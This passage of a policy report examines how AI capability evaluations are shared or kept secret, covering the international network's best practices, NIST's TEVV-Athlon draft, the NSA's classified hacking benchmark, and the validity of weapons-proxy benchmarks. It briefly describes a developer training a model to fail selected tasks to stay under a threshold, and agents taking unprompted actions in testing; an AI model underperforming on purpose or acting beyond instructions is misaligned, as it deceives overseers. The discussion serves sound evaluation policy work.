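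The statement left five questions open. By July 2026 members had published papers on three of them, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports.

| Open question | Members' papers by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models, which explain how the measured ability could lead to harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators prioritise when money, people and time are short? | France: decide which results would change a decision, and start with light tests |
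| What information should they share? | Canada: be as open as possible, but withhold hazardous test data and ways round safeguards |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should they test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: identify the relevant risks and build realistic test environments |

The open question about risk models matters because a proxy benchmark is evidence of danger only if someone can explain how the tested ability would help an attacker. Some attendees pointed out that not all evaluations measure risk, and a public mathematics test, for example, does not. But an institute that reports a virology score as evidence about weapons needs such an explanation.

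The Network completed its first best-practice document that July, when its members met in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models, and assumes that they will use tests somebody else has built. It covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions that software can mark. The exclusions are extensive:

- tests of safeguards, including whether a model refuses dangerous requests
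- tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks on their own
- assessments that need a specialist to judge the work
- tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of human uplift
- "open-world" evaluations, a new type that sets models long and messy real-world tasks

The document also leaves out how to build a test and interpret its results. Its advice would cover the accuracy scores in Scale's DualChem, but not the refusal rates, the comparison of people with and without a model, or the writing of the questions. Most of the methods that come closest to measuring a real threat are outside its scope. However, the Network says many of the document's practices apply to agents too, and it refers readers to other guidance on several of the missing topics.

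The Network's most useful contribution to comparability is to distinguish scoring answers from generating them. It says that scoring should always be comparable. If one institute gives credit for a half-right answer and another does not, their results may differ because of the marking. The requirements for generating answers are less strict. Evaluators should use the same prompt across models if they want to know whether it suits one better than another. To find out what each model can do, they may need different prompts, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its abilities.

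Tests for dangerous abilities usually belong to the second case. Their results depend partly on how hard each team tried, which will differ between teams. The Network asks evaluators to record every change they make to the protocol, why they made it and what effect it had. Readers can use those records to spot a weak effort, but they can't correct the score for it.

If testers try fifty prompts and report the best score on the same questions, some of the improvement will be luck. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap. Testers look closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the questions to tune their prompts and settings, and report their score on the remaining 20–30%, which they should not look at during tuning. The Network calls failing to separate tuning from reporting one of the most common and most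 serious mistakes in elicitation.

The separation makes scores less precise. An evaluator with 600 questions, as in DualChem, would report a score on 120 to 180 of them. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error would rise from four points to between seven and nine. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set could tune on a smaller share. But specialist questions on chemical or biological hazards are expensive to write, so few institutes will have one that large.

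The Network also acknowledges that automating marking can push evaluators towards abilities that software can score easily, and so towards proxies for what they wanted to measure. It advises them to check automated marks against human judgement on a sample of answers. That would catch bad marking, but not a badly chosen construct.

### Tailored assessments and the European code

NIST goes further towards separate tests in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST announced the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

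The trade site Corporate Compliance Insights lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first sets out what it needs to know, then designs measurements to fit. It tests its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" tied to the concepts it cares about. Finally, it interprets the evidence. The site warns companies against trying to show that a system has "passed TEVV", since a passing score can create false confidence.

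The framework covers systems from simple statistical models to AI agents, and focuses mainly on how a system performs where an organisation uses it. It could help a hospital or a bank a good deal, but two weapons laboratories that followed it might have little in common beyond the order of their steps. NIST took a similar approach in 2025, when it outlined a testing standard as an overarching framework to help practitioners design suitable tests for specific systems. It intended the standard to fit alongside those of the international bodies ISO and IEC.

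The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network's document, Appendix 3 of the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the score reflects what the model did and not a fault in the test, such as leaked answers. A result is reproducible if another team can get the same result by following the same steps. These requirements concern the quality of the evidence, and a developer could in principle meet all three with a test that nobody else uses.

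### Two biology tests, 55% and 70%

Suppose two institutes follow the same guidance and test the same new model, because both worry that it could help someone make a biological weapon. They choose different tests. Each switches off the model's safeguards, publishes its settings and gives its questions to a large group of biologists with PhDs. Their invented results look like this:

| | First institute | Second institute |
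|---|---|---|
| Construct | Finding the fault in a failed procedure | Knowledge of virology |
| Questions | 300, open-ended | 400, multiple-choice with four options |
| Model's score | 55% | 70% |
| Margin of error | 5.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Score from blind guessing | About 0% | 25% |
| Biologists' score | 40% | 80% |

Neither score is a fluke of a small sample. The model beat the biologists on written troubleshooting, with 55%, but did worse than they did on virology, with 70%. The lower score is therefore probably more worrying, although the percentages alone would suggest the opposite.

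Part of the 15-point gap also comes from the format. If the model guesses blindly when it doesn't know an answer, it needs to know only 60% of the virology answers to score 70%, because it will guess a quarter of the remaining 40% correctly. Guessing hardly helps on the open-ended test.

The reader cannot conclude that the model is better at virology than at troubleshooting, since the virology questions may be easier. The average score, 62.5%, would not measure any ability. If the institutes had tested two different models, the reader could not tell which knew more. The margins of error don't resolve these problems, because they show only how far each score might move with another sample of similar questions. NIST's AI 800-3 likewise separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from more general accuracy.

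Now suppose both institutes had given their construct the same name, such as "biology knowledge useful to an attacker". Scores of 55% and 70% would not prove that the institutes disagreed, because two sound tests of one ability can differ in difficulty. The pattern of scores across models should match, though. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls this convergent validity, meaning that a test should correlate with other tests of the same construct. If the two institutes each tested the same ten models and ranked them in very different orders, at least one test would be measuring something else. Checking this requires results from several models on both tests. Those results could also be used for linking, which puts scores from different tests on one scale.

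An official can't tell from either institute's score whether to object to the model's release. The biologists' scores help, but someone still has to decide whether expert-level troubleshooting on paper is dangerous, and the Network's guidance doesn't cover interpretation.

Separate tests also let evaluators pick a flattering one. The Network regards it as best practice for evaluators to preregister their experiments, writing them down and approving them before they begin. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a flattering test, provided outsiders can see the plan.

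### Objections from public comments

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas because of their race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups argue that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure and why, and that these matter more than the method. An institution can carry out an evaluation well and still miss the most important harms.

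This is the most serious objection to shared methods, and it applies equally to weapons. A laboratory could follow every step of the guidance, test a model on textbook virology, report the result correctly and still learn nothing about whether the model helps with the hard parts of an attack. NFHA and its allies want NIST to recommend tests for discrimination in high-stakes fields and to support publicly available, domain-specific evaluation frameworks, so they are partly asking for shared tests in those fields.

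NFHA's trial also showed that a documented method can become impossible to repeat. NFHA used one language model to mark the answers of others, and found that the evaluation would break if the company that provided the marking model withdrew it, even if another team had perfect instructions. Staff who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

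The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. Drawing on their study of 14 models, they point out that two AI agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. They want evaluators to run every task several times, reword the instructions, ask models how confident they are, and report the worst failures as well as the average.

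Most of their examples concern agents doing useful work, where unpredictable failure is a drawback. In tests for dangerous abilities, unpredictable failure can be more alarming than consistent failure. If a model succeeds at a step 70% of the time at random, an attacker who can recognise a good answer has a 97% chance of getting one in three tries. More tries won't help if the model always fails at the same 30% of steps. Running each question once cannot distinguish these models, so repeated runs seem worthwhile when the stakes are high.

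The researchers also want NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for safety evaluation of agents. That would be hard to apply to weapons tests, because a transcript of a model giving good advice on a pathogen is itself hazardous. For those tests, the Canadian institute's approach of withholding sensitive details is more realistic, though it leaves outsiders with less to check.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that evaluation results are increasingly used in certification, regulation and insurance, and asks NIST to take account of non-technical readers in those fields.

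When NIST opened the consultation, it said it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not appear to have replied to them. The Network's July document addresses some of the same issues. It recommends several trials per question, suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessments and tells evaluators to keep full logs. It leaves out agents, the Princeton researchers' main concern, but the Network's members intend to give agents particular attention next.

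## The case for classified tests run by security agencies

Shared tests and shared methods both require a testing body to tell outsiders much about how it got its scores. US Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead called for a classified benchmark of hacking ability and gave the NSA the final say over it. There are good reasons to keep the tasks in such a test secret, but the reasons for hiding its results and rules are weaker.

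### Reasons for secrecy

A realistic test can contain information that an attacker needs. To find out whether a model could break into a power company, testers would ideally use a copy of a real control network, including weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed. Anyone who obtained the test would then have a list of ways into the real network. Because WMDP is public, it tests knowledge related to the hazard instead of the hazardous information itself, but testers who work in secret can use the real material.

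A realistic test also reveals what the government knows. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes most of the order's approach but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

Encryption is a recent example. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and NIST's centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the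 NSA and two other federal cyber offices publicly acknowledged the discoveries on 2 December without saying which systems were at risk. A public benchmark for this ability would probably have had to name those systems, or at least point to the kind of mathematics involved.

Developers can also game a threshold once they know it. Suppose the NSA announced that it would ask for early access to any model that completed 60 of 100 known hacking tasks. A company whose model completed 62 could train it to fail at four of them and leave the rest of its hacking ability untouched. If the tasks and the threshold are secret, the company does not know what to suppress. Secrecy offers incomplete protection, because the order lets developers ask whether a model under development qualifies. A company that submitted five versions and learned that only the two strongest qualified could roughly estimate the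 threshold.

The NSA knows more than most testers about real attacks, since breaking into foreign systems is part of its work. NIST's centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including a former head of alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. VandeHei therefore probably goes too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the leading models. But the centre's staff are unlikely to have the NSA's classified attack tools, and a test designed without those tools may miss what a well-equipped attacker could do.

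Developers may be unable to protect sensitive tasks either. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which relays the story, notes that Reuters could not verify it. If the report is right, foreign hackers could steal a test that the NSA sent to a company. That is a good reason to run such tests on government computers, but the NSA need not run them, since the agreements NIST's centre signed in May 2026 also allow for classified testing.

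### What section 3 of the order says

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to such models.

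| Body | Building the benchmark and framework | Determination on covered models |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (for the Department of Defense) | Joint lead | Director decides |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (for Homeland Security) | Joint lead | Consulted |
| Treasury | Joint lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director, at the White House | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted | Consulted |
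| NIST (for Commerce) | Consulted | Not named |
| DOE and its laboratories | Not named | Not named |

The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a clause about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director's power covers only the threshold. Hickok takes it to cover the decision on each model as well, which is probably what the White House meant, because the order assigns that decision to nobody else. Under either reading, the director does not have to consult NIST.

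DOE could still take part, since the lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate". Its absence is also understandable, because Section 3 deals only with hacking, while DOE's responsibilities under its 2024 agreement with Commerce were nuclear, chemical and biological. The order does not change tests for those hazards. NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump signed three days later, does give the secretary of energy a role in supporting the order, but that role is to help companies secure data centres and AI technology, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

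Developers who join the framework can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property while it has the model. Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump called off its signing. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

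Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model, but companies cannot refuse the designation. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. The order attaches no legal duty to the designation, and the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model if the company refused to hand it over. Once the model is on sale, however, the agency can test it without asking the company.

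The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, found that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets without saying what resources the benchmark needs. The framework could also miss dangerous models if major developers do not take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### What the government has done since August

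The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

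In August the White House told leading developers that it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, from the tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). This is a large exclusion because testing before release matters more for these models than for those a company can switch off. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

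Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said late that month that the agency was talking to developers and wanted access to "all the models". He did not say whether the arrangement was fully running or whether any company had handed over an unreleased model.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small website that links to the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and reports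 that it came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, including Exemption 1, which protects classified information. This appears to conflict with the August report that the framework was unclassified. The document may contain a few classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Either way, companies are deciding whether to join a programme whose terms the public cannot read.

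By December the programme appeared to have more force than the order suggests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name these models, give their scores, or say whether the classified benchmark played any part. The government has other ways to stop a release. Earlier in the year it used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. Section 3 does not authorise compulsory approval, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws intact.

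### What NIST's centre stopped publishing

While the NSA's role grew, CAISI, as NIST's centre was then called, stopped publishing its assessments of models' capabilities and relative performance, which had been the main public source of government test results. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop about a week after Trump signed the order, but it went on testing models internally. The main account is *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. It relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the halt would last while the government implemented the order.

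The order contains no such instruction and does not mention NIST's publications. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. In her quoted reply, the White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but did not address the halt.

Even before the order, officials had begun to restrict what CAISI said. In May the White House told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the same Wall Street Journal story. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the material from its website without explanation.

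The agencies finished the framework in August, but the reports had not resumed by November. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The first claim is too broad, because NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July, as Kelley reported, and issued its TEVV-Athlon draft in August and its draft on uplift in November.

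The centre, by then called CAISSI, published guidance with the NSA and CISA on 16 October. It sets out ten practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions without being told to during training or testing. For example, organisations should limit an agent's network access and be able to shut it down quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Scale, not the centre, published the DualChem results later that month.

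All of this is either advice on testing and containing models, a new testing programme, or a partner's work. None of it replaces the assessments in which the centre published its findings on particular models. The halt therefore seems to cover those assessments but not the centre's work on methods.

### The centre's budget, leadership and independence

The Associated Press story of 8 November also describes a weak institution. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, Transformer reported that the British body had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the United States, which produces most of the leading models, spends far less than Britain on its civilian testing body.

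The centre has had no permanent leader for months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. People attributed the move partly to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The story gives no example of an altered finding. But because the arrangement is informal, no published document sets out what the White House may see or ask for, and outsiders would struggle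 to tell if it interfered.

The centre had limited influence even before this. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline, but the findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. The companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have passed on its findings in private, so this is not strong evidence that its tests were worse.

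### What the critics object to

Hickok complains that outsiders cannot check the classified test. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or assesses vehicle safety, it publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can review. Congress's intelligence committees can still question the NSA, but the order does not require the agency to report anything unprompted.

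The lack of checking is a practical problem as well as a democratic one. Benchmarks contain mistakes, which are often found by people outside the team that built the test. A hacking task might have a broken target that no model could attack, or a shortcut that lets a model succeed without skill. In a secret test, such faults could distort designations for years.

The NSA can keep the tasks secret and still publish some results. The December statement on encryption told the public that a problem existed and that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, without revealing where the weaknesses were. The NSA could similarly publish a model's score and margin of error, which would be of little use to a hacker. It has a better case for hiding the threshold, because a known threshold is easier to game. It could still give Congress a dated copy of the threshold before testing a model,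 so that nobody could later change it to suit the result.

The secrecy also makes it hard for allies and civilian agencies to compare results. Suppose the NSA designates one model in September and decides against designating another in December. A foreign institute that learned only the two decisions could not tell whether the second model was weaker or the NSA had raised the threshold or changed the tasks. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention sharing them with other governments or with NIST.

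Allies may also have to wait for the models themselves. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that neither company had confirmed this. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States access, according to a letter from the British institute's director. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it is not always excluded. But the kind of joint testing that NIST and the British institute agreed to in 2024 becomes difficult if one of them has to wait for the other's government to finish.

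Finally, the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to acquire the most advanced models for its own work, and designation leads the government to ask a developer for early access. A low threshold would bring the agency more models sooner. No public evidence suggests that it set the threshold for this reason, but nobody outside the agency can rule it out.

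The NSA also depends on the companies. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). An agency that tests a company's models while trying to keep using them has more than one reason to care about the result.

### The Federation's remedies

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would leave the classified benchmark in place. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. Outside organisations run these centres, and the Federation's examples are those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

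The assessors would have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme under which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor examines them.

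This would partly separate the body that sets the standard from those that check it. A competent assessor could find a broken task or question a badly chosen threshold. But all four centres already work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The NSA could also overrule them, and nobody outside would know unless the centres published something.

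The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money, though it considers the cost manageable. Time could be the harder constraint, because the government has a covered model for at most 30 days. To save time, the assessors could examine the benchmark before any model arrives and check a sample of the NSA's decisions afterwards.

The assessors would help the public only if they could report openly. They could issue the kind of statement that STREAM accepts in place of hazardous details. Without publishing any tasks, an assessor could say how many it had checked, how many were faulty, and whether the NSA had set the threshold before seeing the scores.

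The order does not say what makes a company eligible for early access, so the government could favour its friends. Clear, published criteria for trusted partners would make that harder and give NIST a public role. But they would not show whether the NSA's test was sound, or help a British official compare an American designation with a British score.

Neither remedy deals with comparison. The assessors could address this by running an unclassified hacking test on the models the NSA examines and publishing the scores. Civilian agencies and allies could then run the same test, and the assessors could say whether it ranked the models in roughly the same order as the secret one. DOE's laboratories would be obvious candidates for this work, because sixteen of the seventeen are FFRDCs and their sponsor is DOE rather than the department that houses the NSA.

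## Whether a proxy score tracks the danger it stands for

WMDP, DualChem and the NSA's secret hacking test are useful only if a model's score is related to what an attacker could achieve with that model. Skeptics think this connection is weak. Several steps separate a correct answer from a real attack, and the inference can fail at any of them. If it fails, sharing a test could make matters worse, because every institution would make the same mistake and treat the others' results as confirmation.

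Suppose three institutes use separate tests, each with a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss the model in one case in a thousand, compared with one in ten if the institutes share a single test. Real separate tests probably fall in between, because they can have the same fault. Three sets of written questions from three teams would all miss whatever written questions cannot measure. The objection therefore applies to separate proxies too, though with less force.

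### From one answer to real harm

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can give precise, repeatable results without it. Across a primary school, for example, taller children read better because they are older. Ranking the year groups by height would put their reading in the right order, but height would be useless for telling which of two eight-year-olds reads better. A benchmark has the same weakness if its scores rise only because newer models are better at everything.

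Evidence of construct validity comes in several kinds. Experts can judge whether the questions cover the whole ability. Testers can check that scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability (the convergent validity described earlier) and differ from those on tests of unrelated abilities. Security officials most need evidence on whether scores predict what people manage to do in practice, which researchers call criterion validity, but this kind is the hardest to get.

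Take a harmless question about laboratory work. A student's cells grow well for a week, then die after she moves them to a new flask. What did she probably do wrong? A model correctly answers that she left them too long in the enzyme that loosens them from the old flask. To treat that answer as evidence about biological weapons, an official has to make five inferences:

| Inference | How it can fail |
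|---|---|
| The model knows why these cells died | It guessed, or had seen the answer in training |
| It can find the fault in most failed procedures | The other procedures need different knowledge |
| It can help a beginner at the bench | The beginner describes the problem badly or cannot spot bad advice |
| It can help with a dangerous organism too | The organism is harder to obtain, grow and handle |
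| The beginner could then cause mass harm | Growing an organism is only part of an attack |

If each inference had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The 80% figure is invented, but the chance that all five hold drops quickly as the figure falls below 100%. A larger set of questions makes the first two inferences more reliable but does almost nothing for the other three.

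A proxy score can make a model look more dangerous than it is if beginners cannot use the model's advice, or safer than it is if the model helps in some way that nobody thought to test.

### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched preprints and papers from major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for titles or abstracts that combined "benchmark" with a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They examined the benchmarks in batches and stopped finding new patterns after about 160, but continued to 210 to make sure. Two researchers first labelled ten items separately to settle their definitions. The whole team then divided the set, and a second person checked each label.

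The study found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only for risks their designers specified in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of a known kind of risk, such as new ways around a model's safeguards. Five cover problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety problems, and two test for unforeseen behaviour.

A test for weapons knowledge would belong with the 170, which is not necessarily a fault, because governments know they are worried about pathogens and nerve agents. The danger is that a model might help an attacker in an unexpected way. WMDP is based on the known steps of an attack, so a model that let an attacker skip one of those steps would not score any higher for it.

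The second main finding is that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, report the proportion of answers that pass or fail as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. This criticism applies to tests of dangerous knowledge. If every question counts equally, a model can gain two percentage points by learning either some trivia or the one step at which most attempts fail.

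Yu and colleagues also describe chains of proxies, in which designers turn an abstract idea, such as safety, into a set of scenarios and then reduce the model's responses to a number. Meaning can get lost at both stages. Halving a model's score for toxic language, for instance, does not necessarily halve the harm to its users. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model answers a single message, although people who want help with something difficult usually keep asking.

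To show how far a score is from a measure of harm, the researchers estimated what a chatbot's breaches of copyright might cost its owner. The benchmark supplied only one of the numbers. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6% of requests for copyrighted material when testers used known tricks to get round its safeguards. The researchers combined this with four other estimates:

- about 1% of real conversations use such tricks
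- about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit
- a medium-sized platform handles some 3.65 million queries a year
- damages average about $31,600

Multiplying these gives roughly $14,000 a year. The inputs are crude, and Yu and colleagues offer the result only as an order of magnitude. But copyright is an easy case because courts and platforms keep records. Nobody has comparable figures for how many people would attempt a biological attack with a model's help, or how many of them would get hold of the materials.

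The review is limited evidence about government tests. It covers benchmarks for bias, privacy and offensive language as well as weapons, and the researchers say their exact counts are best read as indicating trends. It shows that weak links between scores and harm are common in the field, but a particular biology test could still track harm well.

Benchmarks can also omit a danger entirely. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies that developers should consider under the EU's code of practice. They sorted the questions with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels had agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. They then identified which abilities and tendencies could contribute to each of the code's four systemic risks.

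| Systemic risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading human oversight |

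No questions covered the ability to evade human oversight, to self-replicate or self-improve, or to automate AI research. There were also none about a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems.

Even the small shares in the table are overstated. The 1.7% for weapons consists of 3,396 questions, nearly all of which concern broader matters such as a tendency to encourage crime. Manipulation's share is so high mainly because the researchers counted "hallucination", or making things up, as part of it, and the sorting model treated most factual questions as tests of hallucination. About 88,600 of those questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions.

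Prandi and colleagues did not search for the best available test of each danger. Of their six benchmarks, three test general knowledge and reasoning, one tests for social bias, one tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and one, Humanity's Last Exam, is a set of very hard expert questions. They left out WMDP and the biosecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using. Counting questions is also a poor measure of quality, since a few hundred good questions on chemistry can be more useful than thousands that touch on it by accident. The study still shows that a company cannot use high marks on popular benchmarks as evidence about weapons or loss of control. Institutions that want to share a test for those dangers will need one built for the purpose.

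### The Los Alamos pilot

Both reviews examined questions and scoring rules, but testing whether a model helps with practical work requires people, a laboratory and a task that will not hurt anyone. Los Alamos, one of the DOE weapons laboratories, arranged such a test with OpenAI. OpenAI said in advance that experts and beginners would use GPT-4o to carry out standard, safe procedures, such as growing cells or putting foreign genes into a harmless organism, as a proxy for more complex tasks that could be used to cause harm.

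*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results of a smaller study than OpenAI had planned, with no experts. The ten participants were Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a later OpenAI model, while the other five could use only the internet. Each had three days to get *E. coli* bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

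On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. An expert stepped in whenever participants got stuck, which probably helped both groups and made any difference harder to see.

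Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with the model having improved people's skills, and that the study was too small to reach statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory went further in its summary, writing that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The paper's more cautious wording is preferable.

The team's observations while preparing the study may be more useful than the scores. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found the video and voice features distracting and mostly went back to reading text, so the team switched to o1. A benchmark of written questions would not have revealed these problems, because it doesn't require anyone to operate equipment.

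The Los Alamos task is itself a proxy because it replaces a dangerous organism with a safe one, as any such study must for safety reasons. But participants did the work themselves, so the task avoids the problem of judging practical skill from written answers.

### A trial with 153 novices

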